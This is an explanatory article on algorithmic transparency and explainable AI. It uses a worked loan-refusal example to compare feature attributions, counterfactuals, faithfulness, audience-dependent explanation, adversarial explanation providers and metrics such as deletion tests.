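# Explanations and algorithmic transparency: what explanations can and cannot show users

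## Algorithmic transparency and the kinds of explanation

Algorithmic transparency means that a given person can find out what they need to know about how an algorithmic system works and makes decisions. Such systems score loan applicants, set insurance premiums, pick the posts in a news feed and estimate for a judge the risk of releasing a defendant. Many use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to past records instead of writing the rules by hand. The resulting model may contain millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or how it generally behaves. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops and tests methods for explaining AI systems.

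The demand for explanations is older than the field. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) recounts that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing regulation require lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. By 2019 the demand was common in AI strategy documents. O'Shaughnessy cites a survey from that year in which 73 of 84 prominent documents mentioned transparency or explainability.

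### What there is to disclose

*Transparency of What?* separates four forms of algorithmic transparency, according to what an organisation discloses. Use transparency tells people that an organisation uses an algorithm and for what. Data transparency covers where the data came from, how the organisation processed them and how good they are. Model transparency concerns how the whole model works, and decision transparency concerns the grounds for one decision. A lender whose website mentions only that a computer scores applications has provided only use transparency. XAI methods aim at model and decision transparency.

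Much of what organisations publish under the name of transparency is therefore disclosure rather than explanation. In Diakopoulos and Koliska's *Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media* (2017), 50 people from journalism and academia discussed case studies of news algorithms in focus groups and identified many things that a newsroom could disclose. Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) lists explanations separately from disclosures, which include source code, public registers of algorithms, answers to information requests and model cards (short documents describing a model). ISO also covers the two in separate standards. *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) classifies the information that different stakeholders may need about a system, while *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) covers methods for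 explaining a system's behaviour and outputs.

People seeking transparency tend to ask for the source code first, but it can be surprisingly uninformative. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) treats publishing the code as a narrow reading of transparency and argues that an algorithmic process cannot be meaningfully transparent unless its data is too. In a machine-learning system, the code may do little more than multiply inputs by weights learned from the data. However, publishing the data can compromise the privacy of the people it describes.

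So the content of an explanation matters a good deal. Users can learn different facts about a system from different kinds of explanation, even when the system is simple enough to check by hand.

### One refused loan, five explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four inputs, with weights that it has fitted to the repayment records of past borrowers:

score = 40 + income (in £1,000s) + 2 × years in current job − 2 × debt (in £1,000s) − 10 × missed payments in the past two years

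The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. Ruth earns £30,000, has been in her job for three years, owes £8,000 and has missed two payments. Her score is 40 + 30 + 6 − 16 − 20 = 40, so the lender refuses her. It could explain the refusal in at least five ways.

| Kind of explanation | What Ruth receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Compared with the average applicant: missed payments −15, income −5, debt −4, time in job −4 | Why did I get this score? |
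| Counterfactual explanation | With an income of £40,000 you would have got the loan | What would have had to be different? |
| Similar past case | A past borrower earned £31,000, had three years in the job, owed £8,000, had missed two payments, and defaulted within a year | What happened with people like me? |
| Global summary | Across all applicants, income moves the score by 14 points on average, missed payments by 7, debt by 6 and time in job by 5 | What matters to the system in general? |
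| The model itself | The formula and the cut-off of 50 | How does the lender compute anyone's score? |

The attribution, the counterfactual and the past case are local explanations: each concerns a single output. The summary and the formula are global explanations, which describe the model's behaviour for everyone. Local and global explanations can highlight different factors and both be correct. For example, income matters most across the lender's applicants, but missed payments counted most against Ruth.

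Sorting explanations by the question they answer comes from work on older kinds of software. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) adapted the idea to machine learning, pairing each type of explanation method with questions such as Why, Why not, What if and How to be that (what change would produce a different result). In this scheme, a local attribution answers Why and a global one answers How.

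A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output, and it always needs a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who earns £35,000 and has five years in the job, £6,000 of debt and 0.5 missed payments. This applicant scores 68 points, and Ruth scores 28 fewer. For a formula like this one, each input's share of the difference is its weight times the gap between Ruth's value and the average. Income contributes 1 × (30 − 35) = −5, missed payments contribute −10 × (2 − 0.5) = −15, and the shares of all the inputs add up to −28.

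When inputs interact, it is less obvious how to divide the effect between them. Suppose the lender deducts a further 10 points from anyone with more than £7,000 of debt and at least two missed payments. The most widely known way to divide those points is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, records how the score changes at each step, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Here that splits the extra 10 points evenly. Ruth would see −9 for debt and −20 for missed payments, with no sign that 10 of those points come from the combination and would disappear if she fixed either problem.

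*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the conditions that single out this division: the shares and the baseline must sum to the output, an input at its baseline value must get zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much in every combination. But the theorem assumes a rule for the model's output when some inputs are absent, and the shares depend on that rule. If Ruth is compared with a borrower who only just got a loan, with an income of £25,000, three years in the job, £5,000 of debt and one missed payment (51 points), her income contributes +5 instead of −5. Both figures are correct, but a user who sees only one of them, without the baseline, cannot tell whether her income helped or hurt. The same choice arises in US credit regulation. O'Shaughnessy reports that one sample method in its official notes is to pick the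 factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, which for Ruth means missed payments and then income.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand an automated decision about them, contest it, or get a different one next time. Their definition holds all other variables constant and prefers the smallest change. Ruth's case shows that "smallest" can be ambiguous. An extra £10,000 of income, £5,000 less debt, one fewer missed payment or five more years in the job would each have been enough. Each change is worth exactly 10 points, and the formula doesn't rank them. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several diverse counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the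 single closest one.

Holding everything else constant can also mislead. If Ruth finds a new job at £40,000, her years in the job drop to zero and her score is 44, so the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was poor advice for her, even though it described the formula correctly. Wachter and colleagues anticipate this problem and propose calculating changes in income and career together, which for Ruth gives an income of £46,000.

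A similar past case works by precedent. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote one for a car-insurance customer who missed the cheapest premium: it described an earlier customer of about the same age and driving record who had an accident the following year. From her own version Ruth learns something about the evidence behind the score, which neither the attribution nor the counterfactual contains. She does not learn which of the four resemblances counted, or how far she was from a loan. (The same study tried a "demographic" style too, with statistics on how people of the same age, gender, income or occupation fare.)

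The formula is the most informative of the five because Ruth can use it to work out any counterfactual herself. But it does not explain why a missed payment subtracts 10 points, and she cannot tell from it that one of the missed payments was somebody else's.

### Post-hoc explanations and faithfulness

Ruth's lender uses a model that most of the people who need to understand it can understand as it stands. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) call this a directly interpretable model in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. If the lender replaced the formula with a large neural network, giving Ruth the model would no longer help her. A separate method would have to compute an explanation after training, which is called a post-hoc explanation. One common type is a surrogate, a second, simpler model that approximates the first.

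Post-hoc explanations raise the problem of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose an analyst summarises the lender's system as "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments", and the rule matches nine in ten of the system's decisions. The rule is plausible and gives the correct decision for Ruth. But an applicant with her record and an income of £60,000 scores 70 and gets the loan, and Ruth could not tell from the rule that income counts.

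Even a surrogate model that matches a tool's outputs may not show how the tool produces them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not.

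Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. She concludes that developers should build interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, and that they can often do so without losing accuracy. A short list of rules using only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. The argument is convincing against surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but less so against narrower statements. For example, "With an income of £40,000 the score would have been 50" is exactly true of the lender's formula and much shorter than it.

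Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against the all-or-nothing standard. Any explanation that simplifies will fail on some inputs, so they propose asking whether it is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. How to measure this is itself a research topic. They also warn that claims of inherent interpretability need to be verified. Researchers once considered attention weights, which indicate how much a language model draws on each word, inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this.

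### Who wants an explanation

*Transparent to whom* argues that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, and that people rarely ask who that audience is. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, list the possible roles, most of which are involved in a loan. The developer wants to find faults and improve performance. An auditor, perhaps from the financial regulator, checks whether the system complies with the law. The loan officer, who makes the decision, must judge how far to rely on the score. Ruth, who is affected by the decision, wants to know the reason for it and to challenge or change it. The ordinary user of a consumer product is in a different position, because someone planning a drive on a phone enters the request, chooses the route and lives with the result. Tomsett and colleagues also include the people whose records were used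 to train the model, who may not know that it exists.

These people's interests can collide. The more Ruth knows about the formula, the more the lender may worry that applicants will game it.

They also need different explanations. In a loan scenario much like Ruth's, Arya and colleagues give the loan officer examples of similar past applicants, the refused applicant a contrastive explanation close to a counterfactual, and a bank executive a surrogate of the whole model. In the demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), the follow-up on the same IBM toolkit, a data scientist inspects an interpretable model. An explanation's usage context is the purpose for which a person seeks it, such as auditing a model, making a decision with its help or changing its settings.

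All these pairings concern what an explanation contains, not what a person takes from it. Tomsett and colleagues use "explanation" for what the system supplies and "interpretation" for what the person forms from it.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of test for whether an explanation works. The levels differ in whether people take part and in how realistic the task is.

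Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed metric as a proxy for an explanation's quality and involves no people. For example, a researcher might count how many inputs a counterfactual changes, assuming that fewer changes are easier to follow. This is inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have already validated the type of model. Without such experiments, the assumption about what is easier to follow is untested.

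Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay volunteers, a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change to alter an output. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the system's output. This can reveal a misunderstanding of Ruth's attribution. A volunteer might be told that she scored 40, that the cut-off is 50 and that two missed payments lowered her score by 15 points, then asked what would happen if she had missed only one. The volunteer could naturally halve the 15 and predict a score of 47.5 and a refusal. The formula gives 50 and a loan, because the 15 was relative to an average of half a missed payment. Concluding from the attribution that each missed payment lowers the score by 7.5 points is an out-of-scope inference, meaning one that the explanation does not support.

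Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its real users on the real task. For example, a study might give loan officers actual files and count how many of the system's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when another human explains. Such studies take a lot of time and need experts willing to take part, but they directly test how well the system serves its purpose.

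Success at the real task does not prove that users have learned how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation. They would make better decisions, even though every highlight misled them about which words the classifier had used.

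## The argument that explanations give transparency only for particular uses

Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined users make good decisions while misunderstanding the classifier completely. So an explanation can succeed at one aim and fail at another. Several philosophers and XAI researchers conclude that nobody can judge whether an explanation has made a system transparent without asking for whom and for what. Their argument has three premises:

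1. People want transparency so that someone can do something: check a system, contest a decision, control the system's behaviour, or judge how far to rely on it.
2. Every explanation selects some facts and leaves out others.
3. A selection that serves one aim can fail another.

If all three are true, calling a system "explained" conveys little until the speaker names a user and an aim.

Ruth's refusal shows how a true explanation can still fail. Suppose that one of the two missed payments on her record belongs to a stranger with a similar name. The lender tells her that an income of £40,000 would have got her the loan. This is true, and it helps her if she wants to plan for next year. But it also leads her to look for a better-paid job, when a letter correcting the record would add the same 10 points and get her the loan now. A regulator could also read a thousand explanations like hers without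 finding out whether the lender treats men and women differently.

### Why every explanation leaves something out

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and their biases influence the choice. The choice also depends on a contrast, because people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else. Suppose Ruth's brother has the same record as she does but earns £45,000, which gives him 55 points and a loan. If she asks why the lender refused her and not him, the whole answer is income. But in the attribution against the average applicant, income accounted for only 5 of her 28 missing points.

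People could in principle break these habits. But Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives a reason to think that leaving things out is useful in itself. A subway map is easier to understand because it distorts the distances between stations and the position of the tunnels, though it must still show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for such representations, which are true enough for some purposes and not for others, as a subway map is for a passenger crossing the city but not for an engineer digging a new tunnel, who would be in danger relying on it.

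Páez still wants a simplified model of a black box to be as faithful as possible, with its limitations fully disclosed, because a user who doesn't know where the model fails may be worse off than one who has no model at all.

What to leave out also depends on what the listener already knows. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo argued in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006) that people use explanations to fit new information to their existing beliefs. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, turn a similar idea into mathematics. In their example, Bob asks his friend Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers that she was just in Rome. Bob knows that she could have got the tan in Rome if it was sunny there, or from some other cause, such as a tanning salon. Write each possibility as (Rome, sun, salon), with 1 for true and 0 for false.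 Five of the eight combinations would leave Alice tanned: (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1). In the simplest version of the model, Bob updates his beliefs like this:

P(possibility | answer) ∝ P(possibility) if the answer is true in that possibility, and 0 otherwise

"Because I was in Rome" is true only if Rome contributed to the tan, which leaves (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). If Bob considered all five possibilities equally likely, his probability that it was sunny rises from 3/5 to 1, although Alice never mentioned the weather. If he had already heard that it rained in Rome all week, no possibilities would remain, and he would be as puzzled as before.

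Harding and colleagues also count a listener's "downstream interests" among the facts that determine how good an explanation is. If Bob is thinking of going to Rome for a tan, Alice has told him what he needs. If he wants to know whether she used a salon, her explanation isn't enough, because only one of the two remaining possibilities includes the salon.

The account concerns ordinary causal explanation between people, but it applies easily to Ruth's case. When the lender writes that two missed payments lowered her score, Ruth can infer that the record is wrong, because she knows she missed only one. The loan officer doesn't learn of the error from reading the same sentence.

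### Explanation as a way of enabling inferences

Philosophers call a theory of explanation pragmatic if it judges an explanation partly by how well it suits its audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) describes an explanation on a non-pragmatic theory as the correct answer to a question, and on a pragmatic theory as a good answer to give to a particular audience. A correct answer that the listener cannot follow is therefore an explanation only on the non-pragmatic theory.

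*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) gives the most developed version of this argument for AI. It defines a system as explainable, in a given context, to the extent that an explainer can give an audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for the purposes at issue. In the paper's example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks, he says that he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. His knowledge hasn't changed, but the purpose is now repair, which requires inferences that only Jill can make.

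Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital project in which Sendak and colleagues built a tool to detect sepsis. Clinicians had no interest in an explanation of what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know what data the model used, how the developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. Theunissen and Browning (2022) call this an institutional explanation, one that shows why a system is reliable and suited to its task. They think medical professionals need it more than the post-hoc explanations that help engineers catch errors. In an experiment on Facebook's News Feed, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) compared how well different explanations served different functions of transparency. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked in a survey which qualities of an explanation matter for which use.

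One worry is that anything could count as a good explanation, given an unusual enough audience and purpose. Nyrup and Robinson give an example in which an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an account of the stars' influence would count as a good explanation.

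Nyrup and Robinson accept this result but argue that it is only a minor problem, because in nearly every real conversation the relatives also want a true story, which an appeal to the stars cannot give them. Anyone who thinks that coherence should be the only goal must defend that as an ethical position, against the widely accepted principle that doctors owe patients the truth. This reply works up to a point, but it makes truth one purpose among others, which those others may sometimes outweigh. Nyrup and Robinson explicitly want to allow this with the terminally ill. A reader who thinks that a false explanation is never a good one will reject the framework here, but can still accept all three premises of the argument.

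In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (2026), Nyrup and a new group of co-authors keep faithfulness as one condition of a good explanation and add fit with people's goals, tools and contexts. They also now describe explanation as an interaction instead of a transfer of information. An interaction would suit Ruth, who would naturally respond to "you missed two payments" by asking which two.

### The objection from inspectable models

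Rudin's case for interpretable models casts doubt on the premise that every explanation includes some facts and omits others. If the lender publishes the whole formula, it leaves out nothing about how it computes the score, and every user can get whatever they need from it.

Páez quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who points out that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Páez adds that even a fairly simple model is opaque to someone without the background to read it.

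Even a very simple model can be hard to understand. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams from camera images, using the rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes congestion at one junction more likely. The rule is equally simple whichever pixels it uses, but how well people can understand it depends on what those pixels show. If they show the turn-off onto a main road leading to the junction, an engineer can work out what the rule means and whether roadworks will disrupt it. If they are scattered across several cameras, nobody can connect them to anything. If they show a car park on the other side of the city, people can see what the rule refers to but not why it works.

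They also examine a real model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. It is a linear function of nine inputs, its predictions of recovery were 88% accurate on external data, and its developers said it had good interpretability. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it suits neuroscientists, who can compare its inputs with earlier findings about the same brain networks. But a family deciding about life support wants to know how often the model has been wrong about patients like theirs, and they can't learn that from the weight on the connection between two brain networks.

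Rudin would probably deny that scattered pixels make an interpretable model, and she treats interpretability as specific to a domain. Her position is therefore closer to the pragmatic one than it first appears. But an important part of the objection still holds, because Ruth no longer depends on the lender's choice of facts once she has the formula. An inspectable model lets users select the facts themselves, which is a great advantage for those who can.

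### The objection from rights

The premise that people want transparency in order to do something faces a moral objection. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and it did not show students the evidence or the grounds. A student who has already gone home and does not intend to appeal would have no practical use for an explanation, but it still seems wrong to refuse her one. Perhaps people simply have a right to know why the state, or a bank, has treated them as it did.

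The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the best-known defence of such a right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), but she bases it on what she calls informed self-advocacy, arguing that people need explanations to represent their own interests within institutions that have power over them. That is itself a use, although a very broad one. The right also would not determine what explanation the student should receive. Pamuk complains that philosophers who defend the right have neglected this question, and asks whether a list of the phrases that the algorithm weighs heavily would be enough or whether people need something else.

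Nyrup and Robinson can answer much of the objection, because in their framework the purpose of an explanation can be something the audience *should* be able to do, whether or not they want to do it. The student should have been able to challenge the decision, even if she would not have done so. The premise should therefore say that transparency matters because of what people could do with it, and an institution that owes someone an explanation cannot first require her to say how she plans to use it. In practice, one explanation may have to serve several uses, which is harder than serving one.

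### Who chooses the purpose

If the quality of an explanation depends on its purpose, whoever chooses the purpose can pick one that their explanations already serve. A lender could say its explanations are meant to help applicants improve their scores, send each applicant a counterfactual, and truthfully report that the explanations work. Applicants would learn how to raise their scores but not whether the scoring formula is fair.

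Pamuk argues that this is a general feature of counterfactual explanations. She grants that they help people get what they want, but says they also place responsibility for the outcome on the individual. She imagines a child-protection algorithm that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. The parents could hardly refuse, and would have no way to question the connection between the instruction and the result. A system usually produces only a few of the possible counterfactuals, so its designers gain power over how the parents live.

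Disclosing more does not necessarily solve the problem. Pamuk expects full technical disclosure to empower the experts who can read it, and these are often contractors from the companies that built the system. *Seeing without knowing* (2018), by the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, criticises the ideal of transparency more broadly. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), Ananny and Crawford argue that this ideal wrongly equates seeing a system with knowing it and assumes that the system will not change while people examine it. Pamuk also attributes to them the argument that transparency achieves little if citizens cannot impose sanctions on the officials they are watching.

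Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow the public-policy scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation merely releases information, and effective transparency, where the audience can understand and use it. As an example of people making transparency effective for themselves, they describe workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The platform kept workers apart, so they could not compare notes about the clients who hired them. Researchers built a separate service, Turkopticon, where workers could see how clients had behaved and act together to get better jobs. The workers needed to know how clients behaved, and an explanation of the platform's software would not have helped them much.

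Nyrup and Robinson concede that their framework does not decide whose purposes should count. It does require people to state the purpose openly, so that it can be argued about. This is better than a lender merely announcing that its system is "explainable", but it protects Ruth only if someone other than the lender has a say. Pamuk would have public officials justify the whole system by explaining why it optimises the measure it does, how well the developers trained it to do so, and who gains and loses from its use. Her case rests on political argument, and it would take evidence to show whether ordinary citizens would find such justifications easier to use than technical explanations.

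### When explainer and recipient are opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, examine explanations given by parties that would prefer to conceal how they made a decision. In a cooperative context, such as debugging or scientific research, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial context, the parties' interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a customer knows she may use its explanation to argue discrimination, so it has an incentive to give one she cannot contest.

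Post-hoc methods leave the provider so many choices that it does not need to lie. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is usually no single true reason for a complicated black box's decision that an explanation could get right or wrong. They identify four things that the provider controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data with which the method compares a person. They use standard public datasets to show how much these choices matter.

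- **Method and settings.** They applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction about the same person's income. One gave a large share to the person's age, while another gave the largest share to capital gains. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.
- **Shape of the model.** They trained two models on the credit data, with accuracies of 76% and 74%. For a typical individual, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
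- **Reference data.** In an invented example with two groups of people, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everyone moved almost the whole attribution from one input to the other.

Ruth's lender has the same freedom even with its simple formula, because its choice of baseline determines whether her income counts against her or in her favour. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing income could compare her with a borrower who earns less, and every number in its explanation would still be correct.

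Bordt and colleagues argue that having an examiner check the explanations would make them redundant. To find out whether the explanations match the system, the examiner must be able to submit cases and see the decisions. With that access, she can test the system for discrimination directly, using data she chooses. The source code and training data would help her catch crude manipulation, but she still could not show which of several plausible explanations is correct. Where society allows the provider no discretion, Bordt and colleagues recommend forbidding black boxes and using interpretable models. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that tests this when interests conflict.

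The experiments establish that a provider has room to choose which explanation to give, but not how often real lenders exploit it, since no lender took part. The division into cooperative and adversarial contexts is also too coarse for Ruth's loan. She and the lender are opponents if she suspects discrimination, but both gain if she learns what would make her a reliable borrower and comes back next year. The lender then has little reason to mislead her, and she can hold it to a statement like "with an income of £40,000 you would have got the loan". Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that post-hoc explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial contexts is therefore convincing for contesting a decision, but less so for planning the next application.

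They also observe that a provider has a reason to be truthful when it must keep dealing with the same recipient, because a false explanation would make the recipient trust it less later. The provider therefore has less reason to be truthful to Ruth, who may apply only once, than to a regulator that returns every year.

### The call to move beyond explainable AI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and several dozen colleagues from universities and technology companies draw a much more sweeping conclusion. They call the field paradoxical and say that attempts to reform it are likely to make things worse. They list 13 problems, including explanations that make people rely more on wrong answers and methods that help developers more than the end-users they were meant for. They mainly propose verification instead, in which experts would test and certify a system's performance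 and users would rely on the certificate. They compare this to the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used for decades because trials showed that it works, although scientists still do not fully understand how.

Their main theoretical argument is the "proxy model paradox". XAI typically explains a black box, M₁, with a simpler model, M₂. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, then M₁ was already interpretable and M₂ was unnecessary. If M₂ does not match, the relation between the two models is opaque and requires a third model, M₃, to explain it. The same dilemma applies to M₃, so the series either continues forever or ends in a model that makes the whole series unnecessary.

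The argument fails at the second step, which assumes that an incomplete explanation is useless until something else explains its gaps. Passengers can use a subway map without a second map of its distortions, as long as they know roughly what the map is good for. A surrogate model that works in a known range of cases can be useful in the same way, which is why Páez insists on disclosing the limits of simplified models. The paradox also doesn't apply to explanations that involve no second model, such as Ruth's counterfactual, which anyone with access to the lender's system can confirm by entering the higher income.

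The evidence is also narrower than the conclusion. Afroogh and colleagues judge XAI mainly by whether it gives users appropriate trust in AI systems, which was the goal of a programme launched in 2016 by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They acknowledge that explanations help developers find faults and sometimes increase users' trust. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. This is a serious failure, but it shows only that the explanations did not undo the harm of biased predictions, not that they caused it. Most of the evidence concerns trust and reliance, although Afroogh and colleagues also include contesting wrong decisions among the purposes of XAI.

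Their proposal is attractive for those purposes and resembles the institutional explanations that Theunissen and Browning recommend for doctors. A certificate that the lender's system predicts repayment accurately would help the loan officer decide how much to rely on a score, but it would not help Ruth discover that the lender has recorded a stranger's missed payment as hers.

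## Scoring explanations with technical metrics

Ruth's attribution is harder to check than her counterfactual, because no single output of the lender's system corresponds to "missed payments −15". Researchers therefore use computed scores, called technical metrics. Most are meant to measure faithfulness, and a few measure other qualities, such as brevity.

### The deletion test

If an attribution has correctly identified the inputs behind an output, then removing those inputs first should change the output quickly. A deletion test turns this idea into a number:

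1. Rank the inputs by their attributed importance.
2. Replace the top input with a neutral value and run the model again.
3. Do the same with the next input, and continue until none of the original values remain.
4. Plot the output after each step and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the output fell sooner, which counts as more faithful.

In Ruth's case the output to explain is a refusal, so we track how far she falls short of the average applicant. "Removing" an input here means replacing her value with the average.

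| Input replaced | Ruth's score | Points short of the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 28 |
| Missed payments | 55 | 13 |
| Income | 60 | 8 |
| Debt | 64 | 4 |
| Time in job | 68 | 0 |

If the whole sequence counts as one unit wide, the area is (28/2 + 13 + 8 + 4 + 0/2) / 4 = 9.75. An explanation that ranked the inputs in the opposite order would produce shortfalls of 28, 24, 20, 15 and 0, and an area of 18.25. Ruth's attribution passes easily, because its area is well below the average of 14 for random orders.

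Researchers apply the same procedure to images, by replacing pixels, and to signals. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), a paper on faults in electricity supply, replaces blocks of 64 measurements with zeros. It also uses insertion, the reverse of deletion, which starts from a blank input and restores the most important parts first, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

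### Overlap, stability and compactness

Overlap metrics compare an explanation with a region already known to be correct. Suppose a radiologist marks 100 pixels of a scan as a tumour, and a heatmap highlights 80 pixels, of which 60 lie inside the mark. One common score divides the 60 shared pixels by the 120 pixels that are in at least one of the two regions, which gives 0.5.

This can penalise an explanation for the model's faults. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions image data in which a watermark happened to indicate the right answer. If a classifier relies on the watermark, a faithful heatmap will highlight it and have no overlap with the object in the picture. An expert's marks can also be incomplete, because a model may use a real pattern that nobody has noticed. Some researchers avoid that problem by building the data themselves, for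 instance by adding artificial lesions to brain scans. They then know which pixels contain the relevant information, though not which of them the model used.

Stability metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input barely does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, define one for an input x with explanation φ(x):

L(x) = the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x

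The bars denote distance, so L is the biggest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. The researchers found that many popular methods were unstable. They altered one photograph of a dog so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The classifier's confidence moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the heatmap changed dramatically.

A high L can reflect a real jump in the model rather than a flaw in the explanation. Take the version of the lender's formula that deducts 10 more points from anyone with over £7,000 of debt and at least two missed payments. Two applicants with Ruth's record owe £7,000 and £7,100. SHAP gives the first −2 for debt and −15 for missed payments, and the second −7.2 and −20. Dividing the distance between the explanations (about 7.2) by the distance between the inputs (0.1) gives an L of at least 72. A smoother explanation would hide the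 jump in the lender's rule at £7,000. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should show such jumps depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every quirk, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs an explanation that ignores them. They also state that L has no ideal value. A method that gave every applicant the same attribution would have an L of zero, the lowest possible score.

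Compactness is the simplest metric to compute, and is usually measured as the number of inputs an explanation mentions. "You missed two payments" is as compact as Ruth's explanation can be, but it doesn't account for 13 of the 28 points she is missing.

### How the replacement value affects the result

The deletion test replaces each input with a neutral value, and the choice of value can reverse the result even when the model and explanations stay the same. Suppose Ruth's attribution is compared with an alternative that ranks missed payments first, then debt, time in job and income. Lower scores are better. With the average applicant's values as replacements, the original scores 9.75 and the alternative 10.25, so the original wins. With the values of the borrower who only just got a loan, and who earned £5,000 less than Ruth, the original scores 3.1 and the alternative −0.9, so the alternative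 wins.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem when scoring more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The methods' ranking on the deletion metric depended heavily on whether pixels were replaced with black, grey, noise, local averages or another substitute.

They also proved that this happens with linear models. Setting an input to zero changes a linear model's output by the input's weight times its value, while adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise. Methods that rank inputs by weight times value are therefore optimal when the test sets inputs to zero, and methods that rank them by weight alone are optimal when it adds noise, so the researcher's choice of replacement partly determines which method scores best.

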